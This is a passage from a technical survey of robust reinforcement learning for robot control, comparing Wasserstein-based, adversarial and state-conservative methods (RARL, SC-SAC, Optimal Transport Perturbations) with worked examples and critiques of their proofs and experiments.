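The cart example shows how much weaker the relaxed constraint is. For the 1.1 kg cart, the largest squared velocity error is 0.0455², or about 0.0021. If the pushes are spread evenly between −10 and 10 N, the average squared error is a third of that, about 0.0007. The original constraint therefore admits the heavier cart only if ε is at least 0.0021, while the relaxed one admits it once ε reaches 0.0007. The average also depends on which states are sampled. Random actions seldom bring a robot to a full run, so large errors at full speed add little to the average, although the trained policy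 will spend most of its time at that speed.

Even the averaged distance is expensive to compute, so Abdullah and colleagues approximate it. Call it W(φ). It is zero at φ₀, where the two simulators coincide, and since it cannot be negative, its slope there is zero too. The first term of the Taylor expansion that remains is the quadratic one:

W(φ) ≈ ½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H₀ (φ − φ₀).

H₀, the matrix of second derivatives at φ₀, measures how strongly each parameter affects the next states. The permitted parameters now form an ellipsoid. For the cart, with mass as the only parameter, the approximation is W(m) ≈ 0.083(m − 1)². At ε = 0.0007, it permits masses from 0.908 to 1.092 kg, whereas the exact average permits 0.916 to 1.101 kg.

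If g is the gradient of the expected return with respect to φ, the worst parameters for a linear approximation of the return lie on the surface of the ellipsoid, at

φ = φ₀ − √( 2ε / (gᵀH₀⁻¹g) ) · H₀⁻¹g.

The formula moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the return, with larger changes to parameters that have little effect on the next states.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy stays fixed while the algorithm estimates g, moves φ part of the way towards the formula's answer, and repeats. In the second, φ stays fixed and PPO, a successor to TRPO, improves the policy in that simulator. A simulator does not supply derivatives, so the algorithm estimates them by trial. It adds random Gaussian shifts ξ of variance σ² to the parameters, measures the return J(φ + ξ), and uses

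g ≈ (1/σ²) · E[ ξ · J(φ + ξ) ].

A similar formula gives H₀, which needs estimating only once, before training starts.

### Physically impossible dynamics

Abdullah and colleagues first tried a freer adversary, a neural network that learned the transition model and could alter it in any way its weights allowed. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the resulting worst-case dynamics changed the pole's angle without changing its angular velocity. A real pole cannot move this way, even though the networks fitted the training data well. The problem was worse on robots with more joints, where a network has more ways to lower the return.

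Perturbing the simulator's parameters removed the fault. Whatever length or friction the adversary picks, the next state still comes from solving the equations of motion, which keep angle and angular velocity consistent. The adversary also searches over far fewer values, 11 parameters for the Hopper and 21 for the HalfCheetah instead of all the weights of a network.

Like the free network, a next-state ball allows physically impossible transitions, because it limits how far the next state can shift without requiring that a force could have caused the shift. A small radius keeps these displacements small, but the policy may still give up some return to guard against events that cannot happen.

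### Results of the Wasserstein method

Policies were trained on reference simulators and tested on altered ones, with returns averaged over 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On CartPole, the pole's length ranged from 0.3 to 3.0, deliberately including lengths outside the Wasserstein ball. On Hopper and Walker2d, the torso's density varied. The Wasserstein method had higher average test returns than PPO, TRPO, RARL and a method that disturbs the agent's actions. On the two robots, it had somewhat lower returns near the reference density but worked over a wider range of densities. Raising ε widened the range further. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with ε = 0.03 kept high returns over more combinations of density and friction than one trained with ε = 0.005.

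The hardest test varied all the parameters at once, on 1,000 altered simulators per robot. Policies trained against an adversary that controlled only torso density and friction earned returns mostly around 3,000 on Hopper and 4,500 on HalfCheetah. PPO's returns clustered near 1,000 on Hopper and were spread almost evenly on HalfCheetah. Returns were higher still when the adversary controlled every parameter in training.

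Abdullah and colleagues argue that following a gradient should work better than sampling simulators at random once more than a few parameters vary. They did not test this. The natural comparison was EPOpt, which samples simulators and trains on the worst-performing fraction of the runs, but they could not find its code. All of their results come from simulation.

### A penalty in place of an adversary

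Zhang, Wang and Boedecker took a different route in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022). Their method trains only in the nominal simulator and has no second player. It replaces the inner problem with a penalty on the value function. Let w be the parameters of the transition model and w̄ their nominal values, and let w differ from w̄ by a vector of length at most α. A first-order expansion around w̄ then leads to

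Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − α·∫ ‖∇_w P(s′|s,a;w̄)·V(s′)‖ ds′,

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The penalty is large when a small change in the parameters would strongly alter the probabilities of valuable next states.

The formula is more conservative than its uncertainty set requires. The first-order worst case is the norm of the integral, because the same parameters apply to every possible next state. The formula instead takes the norm inside the integral, which never makes the penalty smaller and amounts to letting the adversary pick different parameters for each next state. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker prove that repeated updates converge if α is small enough, a condition the exact robust operator does not need.

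The bounded next-state offset β, which they count as one more model parameter, links the method to next-state sets. To first order, an offset β changes the value of the next state by β·∇V(s′). The worst offset of length ε points opposite the gradient and lowers the value by ε‖∇V(s′)‖, so a penalty on the gradient norm replaces the search over the ball of radius ε.

That shortcut works when V is smooth across the ball. On the platform in the earlier examples, V has a slope of 1 just before the edge, so a cart heading to 2.10 m with ε = 0.02 m gets a penalty of 0.02. But the ball extends past the edge, where the value drops from about 21 to zero. A neural network would smooth the drop somewhat, but a penalty based on the local slope can still miss most of it.

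The experiments come close to disturbing the next state. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker combined their penalty with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored transitions and has no transition model. They therefore treated each recorded next state as the mean of a Gaussian distribution and used that mean as the parameter.

They also use an ellipsoidal adversarial set that extends furthest along the parameters to which the value function is most sensitive, whereas a ball permits equal changes in every parameter. If the normalised gradient of the value is (0.8, 0.6), the set reaches 0.8α in the first parameter and 0.6α in the second.

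The main tests varied one physical parameter at a time in six simulated tasks and averaged the tenth-percentile return over its range, with 1,000 as the maximum. When a four-legged robot had to walk, the adversarial set raised this score from 684 to 970 under changed friction and from 471 to 602 under changed torso density. But when the same robot had to run, the score under changed friction fell from 654 to 537. A generic penalty on the size of the value network's weights did as well as the adversarial set in the overall ranking. Changing all four parameters together on three of the tasks reduced the improvement to about 5 per cent or less.

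Zhang, Wang and Boedecker then transferred policies from simulation to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and ran 50 trials per policy without retraining. In the standing task, the regularised policy performed as well as in simulation, while plain Soft Actor-Critic never reached a standing position. In the walking task, the plain policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The regularised policy bent and moved all four and went faster, but it did much worse than in simulation. Domain randomization, which trains on simulators with randomly drawn parameters, did better than the regularised policy. Part of the gap between simulation and the real robot came from noisy, delayed estimates of the robot's position and velocity, not from the transition dynamics.

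### What later comparisons found

RARL's early lead did not last. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) introduced a competitor, M2TD3, and rebuilt RARL so that its adversary chose simulator parameters instead of forces. The paper attributes RARL's instability to alternating training, in which each player's environment keeps changing because the other player is also learning. In *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust methods, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues add that such training can stall at a pair of policies that does not solve the robust problem.

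*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* supports this with worst-case scores from 2024, averaged over ten runs. With two uncertain parameters on Ant, a four-legged robot, RARL scored −1.77 and M2TD3 scored 4.13. On HalfCheetah, they scored −0.70 and 2.61. Domain randomization also beat RARL on both, though it does not optimise for the worst case.

In 2026 Kim and Sreenath compared several methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to steer a load hanging from a cable. In tests with a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than in training, RARL had an average tracking error of 15.2 cm and crashed in 25 per cent of episodes. PPO, which had no robust training, had an error of 18.2 cm and crashed in 40 per cent. Their own method, which uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to limit the adversary, had an error of 9.4 cm and no crashes.

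The choice of force limit remains a weakness. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that RARL and its successors assume a well-tuned uncertainty set, and that an adversary with too much freedom can choose unrealistically hard conditions. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the protagonist and produce overly aggressive disturbances. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

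### Parameters that change at every step

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) uses a pendulum to illustrate how rectangular uncertainty sets lead to overly cautious policies. The adversary may choose a new mass and length at each step, so it could make the pendulum heavy whenever the controller lifts it and light whenever its momentum would help.

RARL's adversary chooses a new force at each step, and the penalty of Zhang, Wang and Boedecker also treats each transition separately. Abdullah and colleagues instead hold one φ fixed while the policy trains, so their disturbances stay consistent from step to step. This suits a constant error, such as a wrong mass, but offers less assurance against gusts of wind, which change from moment to moment.

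*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* proposes a compromise in which the parameters ψ may drift, but by no more than L per step:

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L.

The worst case then depends on the current parameters as well as the state. If the agent can observe ψ, the Bellman operator is still a contraction, so the values converge. In practice ψ is usually hidden, so a policy based on the current state alone may not be optimal. One of the proposed algorithms therefore gives the policy the previous state and action too, from which it can partly infer ψ. In MuJoCo tests, Zouitine and colleagues report better results than earlier robust methods when parameters drift slowly, without losing robustness on the usual benchmarks.

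A designer could put the same limit on the rate of change of the offset β of a next-state set. The cart's kicks could then no longer reverse at full strength from one step to the next. They could still act when the controller applies no force, because the limit does not make the disturbance depend on the controller's force, as a wrong mass would.

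## State-Conservative Policy Optimization: the worst state near the simulator's next state

An adversary that pushes a robot or changes its mass can cause only the faults that the designer has built into the simulator. Kuang and colleagues see two drawbacks: the designer has to know in advance what may go wrong, and has to control a simulator that can reproduce it. Some faults, such as joint wear or aerodynamic effects, can be too hard to simulate.

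State-Conservative Policy Optimization (SCPO) disturbs the state directly, because any change in the dynamics affects the task only through the states that follow. It trains in the unmodified simulator but scores each transition as if the system had landed in the worst state near the one it reached.

### From distributions to states

Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, had already taken the first step. With a Wasserstein uncertainty set of radius ε around the nominal distribution p₀, the inner problem of the robust Bellman operator is

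min over p with W_q(p, p₀) ≤ ε of E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from p.

This is a search over probability distributions. The duality theorem described earlier, which replaces the adversary's budget with a price λ, turns it into a search over states:

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over s′ of ( V(s′) + λ‖s′ − s̃‖^q ) ] − λε^q }, with s̃ drawn from p₀.

For each nominal next state s̃, the adversary picks the state s′ with the lowest sum of value and price.

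Half of this equality is easy to check. For any permitted p, the expected transport cost E‖s′ − s̃‖^q is at most ε^q, so

E[V(s′)] ≥ E[ V(s′) + λ‖s′ − s̃‖^q ] − λε^q.

Choosing the s′ that minimizes the right-hand side for each s̃ can only lower it further. Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and by the theorem, the best λ gives the worst case exactly.

Hou and colleagues built this formula into the standard advantage actor-critic algorithm. For each observed next state, their version follows the gradient to a worse state nearby, and it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier so that the average transport cost matches the budget. Estimating that average properly requires sampling several next states from the same state and action. They recommend a single sample because training converges faster, but each update then compares the displacement of one transition with the whole budget.

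The only test compared the algorithm with the ordinary version on CartPole. With the force on the cart raised from its default of 10 to values around 100, the robust policy kept the pole up for longer. Small changes made no difference. Both policies failed abruptly once the pole's mass, 0.1 by default, exceeded 1.25.

The budget in this test corresponds to a radius of about 2.4 in the units of the state, which is very large given that CartPole counts the pole as fallen at a lean of 0.21 radians. An exact adversary could topple the pole in one step from any state, which would make all policies equally bad. The improvement must therefore depend partly on the approximate search, which started from a displacement the researchers designed to suit CartPole's dynamics.

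### Replacing the price with a ball

Kuang and colleagues start from the same dual but apply it to a single sampled next state s̃:

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over s′ of { V(s′) + λ( ‖s′ − s̃‖^q − ε^q ) }.

This is the textbook dual of a simpler problem, which is to minimize V(s′) subject to ‖s′ − s̃‖ ≤ ε. If V is convex, the two problems have the same answer, and the price disappears:

min over s′ in B(s̃) of V(s′),

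where B(s̃) is the ball of radius ε around s̃.

(The printed dual has ε where ε^q belongs, which changes only the meaning of the radius.)

When V is convex, the adversary gains nothing by randomizing the next state. Suppose the nominal model predicts a single state x, and the adversary chooses a distribution over next states with mean m. Since the average displacement from x is at most ε, m lies within ε of x. By convexity, E[V(s′)] is at least V(m), so the adversary does at least as well by moving the system to m with certainty.

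As noted earlier, the reduction is also exact when the nominal and disturbed transitions are both deterministic, whatever the shape of the value function.

When the nominal model is random, convexity does not guarantee that the pointwise and Wasserstein-1 adversaries produce the same expected value. Suppose the next state is −1 or 1 with equal probability and V(s′) = max(0, s′), which is convex. With ε = 0.1, the pointwise adversary can lower the value at 1 to 0.9 but cannot lower the value at −1, so the expected value is 0.45. The Wasserstein-1 adversary is limited only in its average displacement, so it can leave −1 unchanged and move 1 to 0.8, which lowers the expected value to 0.40. The single-sample derivation does not account for this difference because it allows each sample its own λ, whereas the full dual has one λ for all samples.

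Kuang and colleagues note that V can be convex in finite-horizon tasks if the rewards, transitions and policy are linear and deterministic. Most control tasks don't meet these conditions. For example, a balancing robot's value is highest near the upright posture and falls on both sides, so it is not convex. Kuang and colleagues therefore treat the derivation as motivation and adopt the ball as a new definition of robustness.

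### What the ball leaves out

The ball corresponds to the Wasserstein set of infinite order introduced earlier. Besides the proof for compact spaces in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives one for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. With −V as the loss, the result is

min over p with W_∞(p, p₀) ≤ ε of E[V(s′)] = E[ min over s′ in B(s̃) of V(s′) ].

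Moving every s̃ to the worst state in its ball produces a distribution within W_∞ distance ε of p₀, so the left side is no larger than the right. Conversely, any distribution within that distance comes from moving each s̃ by at most ε, and no such move is worse than moving to the worst state in the ball, so the left side is also no smaller than the right.

A bound of the same radius on the average disturbance also allows rare long jumps, so a policy's state-conservative value can be higher than its worst-case value under that bound.

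With the same radius, a pointwise adversary and a Wasserstein adversary can have very different effects on the expected value. Suppose the model predicts the state 0, and the value is 10 when |s′| is below 1 and 0 otherwise. With a radius of 0.1, the pointwise adversary can reach only states between −0.1 and 0.1, so the value stays at 10. A Wasserstein-1 adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the state 1, which lowers the expected value to 9. A Wasserstein-2 adversary can move only a hundredth, because the mean squared distance can be at most 0.1² = 0.01, and the expected value falls to 9.9.

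| Radius | Pointwise bound | Wasserstein-2 | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dual formula gives the same answer for order 1. With penalty λ, the adversary either stays at 0, where the value is 10, or moves to 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. The dual is therefore the maximum over λ of min(10, λ) − 0.1λ, which is 9 at λ = 10. Replacing the penalty with a ball constraint gives 10 because this value function is not convex.

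Under the pointwise bound, a policy gains nothing by staying further from a drop than the radius. That is appropriate if the simulator's error has a hard limit. If rare large errors are possible, such as when a wheel slips, the policy may stop much too close to the edge.

### The state-conservative decision process

Kuang and colleagues call the resulting problem a state-conservative Markov decision process. The simulator draws a state, the adversary moves it by at most ε, and the agent acts from the new position. The same happens at every later step, and the adversary also moves the initial state. The objective is

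J(π) = E[ min over s₀′ in B(s₀) of E[ r(s₀′,a₀) + γ·E[ min over s₁′ in B(s₁) of E[ r(s₁′,a₁) + … ] ] ] ].

The policy chooses each action aₜ at the displaced state sₜ′, and the simulator draws the next state from p₀(·|sₜ′,aₜ). The reward also depends on sₜ′, so the displacement changes the state itself and not just the policy's observation of it. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary objective.

Let Q(s,a) be the worst-case return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let U(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions in s. The Bellman equation is

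Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[ min over s′ in B(s̃) of U(s′) ], with s̃ drawn from p₀(·|s,a).

Repeated updates converge to Q by the contraction argument given earlier. The printed proof drops the factor γ in its last steps, so it shows only that errors do not grow. Restoring the factor fixes the proof.

Policy iteration alternates between computing Q for the current policy and improving the policy. The second step has a more serious problem. Kuang and colleagues define the new policy at s as the action distribution μ that solves

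max over μ of min over s′ in B(s) of E[Q_old(s′,a)], with a drawn from μ.

This fixes one distribution for the whole ball, but in the decision process the agent acts after the displacement and can use a different distribution at each s′. The proof that the new policy is at least as good as the old one compares π_new(·|s′) with π_old(·|s′) at every displaced state, and the update does not guarantee that π_new does at least as well at each of them.

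A small example shows that the new policy can be worse than the old one. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose the adversary can move the agent between states 0 and 0.1 but to no other state. At 0, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. At 0.1, the rewards are reversed. The task ends after that action. The old policy goes left at 0 and right at 0.1, so it earns 1 wherever the adversary puts the agent.

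The update optimizes a single action distribution for both states. Going left with probability x earns an expected reward of x at 0 and 1 − x at 0.1, so the lower of the two is highest when x = ½. The new policy therefore goes left with probability ½ at both states, and its expected reward falls to ½.

The remedy is to choose the best action separately at each state:

π_new(s) = the action a that maximizes Q_old(s,a).

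This never lowers the average of Q_old at any s′, so it cannot lower the minimum over any ball. The rest of the printed proof then works. The improvement step needs no ball because Q_old already accounts for future disturbances.

The neural-network algorithm trains the policy to maximize the minimum of U over the ball instead of using the faulty update. U uses the policy's own actions at each displaced state. If the policy could be any function of the state, choosing the best action everywhere would solve this problem. A real network has no such guarantee, as in most deep reinforcement learning.

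### The gradient regularizer

The algorithm still has to find the worst state in a ball for every transition in every training batch. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) cites an earlier result that this kind of search is NP-hard for neural-network losses. Repeated gradient steps would give an approximate answer, but Kuang and colleagues considered them too slow and instead used a gradient penalty like the one in the previous section.

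They measure displacement by the infinity norm, the largest change in any one coordinate, so the ball is a box in which every coordinate can move by ε independently. For small displacements,

U(s′) ≈ U(s) + Σᵢ gᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ),

where gᵢ is the slope of U in coordinate i. Each term involves only one coordinate, so the adversary can minimize them separately. If gᵢ is positive it lowers the coordinate by ε, and if gᵢ is negative it raises the coordinate by ε. Either way, the value falls by ε|gᵢ|, and the total is

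min over s′ in B(s) of U(s′) ≈ U(s) − ε‖∇U(s)‖₁,

where ‖∇U(s)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Kuang and colleagues call this the gradient-based regularizer.

Suppose U(s) = 300, the slopes in three coordinates are 200, −80 and 20, and ε = 0.005. The worst displacement is (−0.005, +0.005, −0.005). It lowers the value by 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, so the regularized value is 298.5.

The approximation gets worse quickly as the ball grows. A bound in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* implies that the error is at most Lε² if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. In this example L = 2,000, so the error is at most 0.05 at ε = 0.005. At ε = 0.1, the penalty is 30 and the error could be as large as 20. The bound does not strictly apply to the networks in SCPO, because they use ReLU units, whose slopes change abruptly at certain points.

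The penalty can also miss a drop in value, as with the cart near the edge. In the example with a drop at distance 1, the penalty is zero for every radius, so at ε = 1 it is off by the full 10. Wang and colleagues likewise consider linear approximations in general inaccurate at moderate and large radii.

Kuang and colleagues checked their approximation on Hopper. They picked a random state, moved it along two perpendicular directions, and plotted the change in value. The surface was close to flat for displacements up to about 0.004, for both a deterministic and a random policy. This supports the approximation at the radius they used, although the published plot covers only one state.

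### Use in soft actor-critic

Kuang and colleagues added the regularizer to soft actor-critic (SAC) and called the result SC-SAC. Besides learning from stored transitions, SAC rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, with a weight α. The critic, a network that estimates Q, learns to match a target computed from each stored transition. In SC-SAC, the target is

r + γ·{ Q(s̃,a′) − ε‖∇Q(s̃,a′)‖₁ − α·log π(a′|s̃) },

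where s̃ is the stored next state and a′ is an action that the policy draws there. The gradient is with respect to the state, including its effect through the action. As in ordinary SAC, Q is the smaller of two critics' estimates. The printed formula omits the norm bars and so subtracts a vector from a number, but the derivation makes the intended term clear. The bonus for randomness stays outside the worst-case calculation.

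The actor, the network that chooses actions, maximizes the same three terms at stored current states:

Q(s,a) − ε‖∇Q(s,a)‖₁ − α·log π(a|s).

SC-SAC therefore needs neither a second player nor access to the simulator's parameters. On one graphics card, the extra gradient increased the time for 1,000 training steps on Hopper from 17.34 to 22.75 seconds, and the average increase over four tasks was about 32 per cent.

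### Experiments

Kuang and colleagues tested SC-SAC on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and InvertedDoublePendulum, in which a cart balances two linked poles. They trained five policies per task from different random seeds, for 200,000 steps on the pendulum and a million on the others. They then changed the mass and friction together, over a grid of values relative to the training simulator:

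| Task | Relative mass | Relative friction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2–1.6 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.5–1.3 | 0.4–1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.6–1.3 | 0.1–2.7 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 0.6–2.6 | 0.4–2.4 |

Each point on the grid is an average over 160 episodes. SC-SAC kept high returns over a wider range of masses and frictions than SAC, and the two methods had almost identical returns in the unchanged simulator. Kuang and colleagues published these results as heat maps, which show where each method fails but give no overall score.

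The paper uses an ε of 0.005 for every task, a value chosen by grid search on Hopper. It rescales each observation coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before applying the disturbance, so the adversary can move a coordinate by at most 0.5 per cent of its standard deviation per step.

The altered robots' next states probably differ from the simulator's by much more than the radius. If the velocity of the cart from the previous section had a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a 10 per cent error in mass would shift its next velocity by up to 0.0455 standard deviations. That is nine times the radius, so the worst-case guarantee would not cover the cart. The experiments are therefore less a test of the guarantee than evidence that training with small disturbances also helps against larger ones.

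In a second test, Kuang and colleagues drew the mass and friction from bell-shaped distributions and recorded 100,000 returns per task. SC-SAC's returns were more concentrated at high values on the three robots. On the pendulum, the two methods had similar returns because only extreme changes affect that task.

#### Other robust methods

The main robust competitor was PR-SAC, a version of SAC in which an adversary interferes with the policy's actions with probability 0.1 during training. SC-SAC had higher average returns on most tasks. PR-SAC also lost performance in the unchanged simulator on several tasks, which Kuang and colleagues attribute to adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favours SC-SAC, because Kuang and colleagues tuned its ε on one of the test tasks but kept the published settings for PR-SAC.

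The experiments also included SAC trained with domain randomization over either the mass or the friction, but never both. These policies coped with changes in the parameter that varied during training but did poorly when the other changed. SC-SAC, which was trained without varying either, coped with both. This supports using SC-SAC against faults the designer has not foreseen, but it does not show that SC-SAC would beat domain randomization over both parameters, which a designer who expected both to change would use.

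#### Ablations and the radius

Removing the regularizer from either the actor or the critic made the policies less robust. The result for the actor is somewhat surprising, since exact policy improvement doesn't require a ball of nearby states. This may be because a network's actions change only gradually from state to state, so it helps to favor actions whose value varies little nearby.

Kuang and colleagues compared radii of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01. Results were fairly stable from 0.001 to 0.005. At 0.01, twice the chosen value of 0.005, SC-SAC learned worse policies that also performed poorly in the altered simulators. A larger radius makes the policy more cautious but also makes the linear approximation less accurate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting the tuning with an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5 per cent of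 the original objective, as in the numerical example above.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the worst-case model. Kuang and colleagues did not compare SC-SAC with a generic penalty on the critic's weights, which had performed as well as the adversarial set in tests by Zhang, Wang and Boedecker. Part of SC-SAC's advantage could therefore come from a smoother critic.

### Later work

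Two later papers propose robust versions of SAC but do not compare them with SC-SAC, so their results do not show how good SC-SAC is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) uses similar tests with altered mass and friction, but compares its method only with SAC and an action-robust variant. *DR-SAC* (2025) compares its method with several standard and robust algorithms, and reports an average reward more than 40 per cent above SAC's when the mass changes by 120 per cent.

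Wang and colleagues instead improved the search for the worst nearby state. They keep the ball but penalize the adversary for concentrating on a single point in it. With one choice of penalty, the minimum over the ball becomes

−η·log E[ exp(−V(s′)/η) ], with s′ drawn uniformly from B(s̃).

Under suitable continuity conditions, the result approaches the true minimum as η shrinks. An algorithm can estimate this result from random points in the ball without a linear approximation.

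In the example with a drop at distance 1, let the radius be 1.1. The true minimum is 0, but the gradient regularizer still gives 10 because the slope at the centre is zero. One eleventh of the ball lies beyond the drop, so the new formula gives about 2.4 for η = 1 and 0.24 for η = 0.1. In higher dimensions, the bad region may fill a much smaller share of the ball, and random points would then rarely land in it.

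Wang and colleagues applied their approach to Q-learning with a table of values. The robust version scored 487 in the original environment, against 469 for ordinary Q-learning. It also scored higher in three altered environments: 394 against 188 in the one labelled "heavy", 443 against 356 in "short", and 418 against 271 in "strong gravity". A table needs a separate entry for every state and action, so these results do not show how well the approach would work on robots like those in the MuJoCo tests.

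## Optimal Transport Perturbations: an average displacement budget

State-Conservative Policy Optimization replaces the bound on average displacement with a ball, which is easier to search. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues start from the average bound and turn its worst case into a function that moves sampled next states. Their method, Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), considers the worst case for both the reward and a safety constraint.

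### Worst-case reward and worst-case cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second signal to the decision process, a cost c(s,a) that the agent must keep low. A robot might incur a cost of 1 in every step in which a joint turns too fast. If J_r(π,p) is the expected total reward of policy π under the transition model p, and J_c(π,p) is its expected total cost, the robust version of the problem is

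max over π of inf over p in 𝒫 of J_r(π,p), subject to sup over p in 𝒫 of J_c(π,p) ≤ B.

B is the safety budget. A policy that solves this problem stays within the budget under every model in the uncertainty set. The worst-case models for reward and safety may differ. For the cart on the platform, a model that holds the cart back might do the most harm to the reward, while one that makes it overshoot might do the most harm to safety. Under rectangularity, the reward and the cost therefore have separate robust Bellman operators, with an infimum over next-state distributions for the reward and a supremum for the cost.

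The constraint limits an expected total, so with B = 100, a policy may break the rule in 100 steps of an episode and still count as safe. This definition does not suit tasks in which a single violation is a disaster.

### The uncertainty set

Let d(s̃,s′) be the price of moving a unit of probability from the nominal next state s̃ to s′. The optimal transport cost between the nominal distribution p₀ and another distribution p is the lowest average price of any plan that turns one into the other:

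OTC(p₀, p) = min over transport plans of E[ d(s̃,s′) ].

The uncertainty set at a state and action contains every p with OTC(p₀, p) ≤ ε. If d is the distance raised to the power q, this is a Wasserstein set with radius equal to the q-th root of ε. If d is 1 for any move, it is a total variation set, which limits how much probability moves but not how far. Queeney and colleagues require only that d is non-negative, lower semicontinuous and zero when nothing moves. Because d need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality, they can measure a displacement as a percentage of the robot's own movement.

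### From transition models to a function

Their Theorem 1 replaces the search over distributions with a search over functions g that send each nominal next state to another state. For the reward, it gives

(𝒯Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ V(g(s̃)) ], with s̃ drawn from p₀(·|s,a),

where g solves

min over g of E[ V(g(s̃)) ], subject to E[ d(s̃, g(s̃)) ] ≤ ε.

The cost version maximises instead. An algorithm can estimate these averages from ordinary recorded transitions.

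The proof compares two problems through their duals. For the search over distributions, Queeney and colleagues use a duality theorem that Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved for general lower semicontinuous prices. It gives the dual from the previous section, with d in place of a power of the distance:

max over λ ≥ 0 of E[ min over s′ of { V(s′) + λ( d(s̃,s′) − ε ) } ].

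The dual of the search over functions is

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over g of E[ V(g(s̃)) + λ( d(s̃,g(s̃)) − ε ) ].

Since g may take any value at any s̃, the best g maps each s̃ to the best s′ for that s̃. The minimum can therefore move inside the expectation, and the two duals are the same.

The remaining step is to show that some permitted function reaches the dual's value. Let λ* be the best multiplier, and let g* pick a minimising state s′ for each s̃. If λ* is positive, g* must use the budget exactly, so that it satisfies the constraint, the penalty term vanishes, and E[V(g*(s̃))] equals the dual's value. The optimal transport plan does use the budget exactly, and the appendix applies this property to g*. That step is valid only if the plan sends each nominal state to a single destination.

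### When one function is not enough

The step fails when the nominal model is deterministic. Suppose the state lies between −1 and 1, the model predicts 0, and the value of the next state is V(s′) = 10 − 10s′². Let d be the ordinary distance and ε = 0.1.

A transport plan can leave 90 per cent of the probability at 0 and send 10 per cent to 1, where the value is zero. The average displacement is then exactly 0.1, and the expected value falls to 9. A function must send all of the probability at 0 to a single point at most 0.1 away, so the lowest value it can reach is 9.9. The theorem's formula gives 9.9, but the true worst case is 9.

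The difference arises because, at the optimal dual multiplier λ* = 10, V(s′) + 10|s′| has three minimisers, −1, 0 and 1. If g* maps to 0, the displacement is 0 and the budget goes unused. If it maps to 1 or −1, the displacement is 1, which is ten times the budget. Only a mixture of 0 with 1 or −1 can have an average displacement of exactly 0.1.

In this example, V is continuous and bounded and an optimal transport plan exists, so the example meets the theorem's assumptions as Queeney and colleagues state them. (The value function with a drop at distance 1, from the previous section, fails in the same way.) The theorem holds only if the second assumption means that a function can describe some optimal plan. They offer compactness of the state space as a sufficient condition, but compactness guarantees an optimal plan, not necessarily one that a function can describe.

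The literature that Optimal Transport Perturbations build on explicitly allows the probability at one nominal state to be split between destinations. Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case plan is a function of the nominal state if almost every nominal state has a unique minimiser. When they calculate the worst-case probability of an event for nominal distributions that concentrate probability on single points, the optimal plan may be random, moving a point with some probability and otherwise leaving it in place. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) likewise uses two-point distributions to approach the worst case around a single predicted point.

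Gao and Kleywegt show that if the nominal model has N equally likely next states and a worst-case distribution exists, the adversary can achieve the worst case by splitting the probability of at most one next state between two destinations and moving each of the others whole. The split affects at most 1/N of the probability, which is a thousandth when N = 1,000 but all of it when N = 1. They also prove that a function, which sends each next state to a single destination, is enough if the state space and the transport cost are convex and the loss is concave. With rewards, a concave loss means a convex value function, which most control tasks do not have, as the previous section noted.

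Randomness in the nominal model can also make the theorem hold. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026), a tutorial on optimal transport, explains that a distribution with a density never needs splitting, because no single point has positive probability. If the model in the example predicted a state drawn uniformly from −0.001 to 0.001, a function could send a tenth of those states to the edge and leave the rest in place. The expected value would again be about 9.

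For a deterministic model f, the theorem's formula reduces to

min of V(s′) over all s′ with d(f(s,a), s′) ≤ ε,

which is the pointwise bound of a next-state set, with d in place of the norm. The formula then overestimates the worst-case reward and underestimates the worst-case cost, and the second error matters more for safety. Suppose the predicted state has an expected future cost of 95, a crash state at distance 1 has a cost of 995, and the budget is 100. With ε = 0.01, a plan can send 1 per cent of the probability to the crash state and raise the expected cost to 104. A function can shift the prediction by only 0.01, which may leave the cost close to 95, so an unsafe policy would pass.

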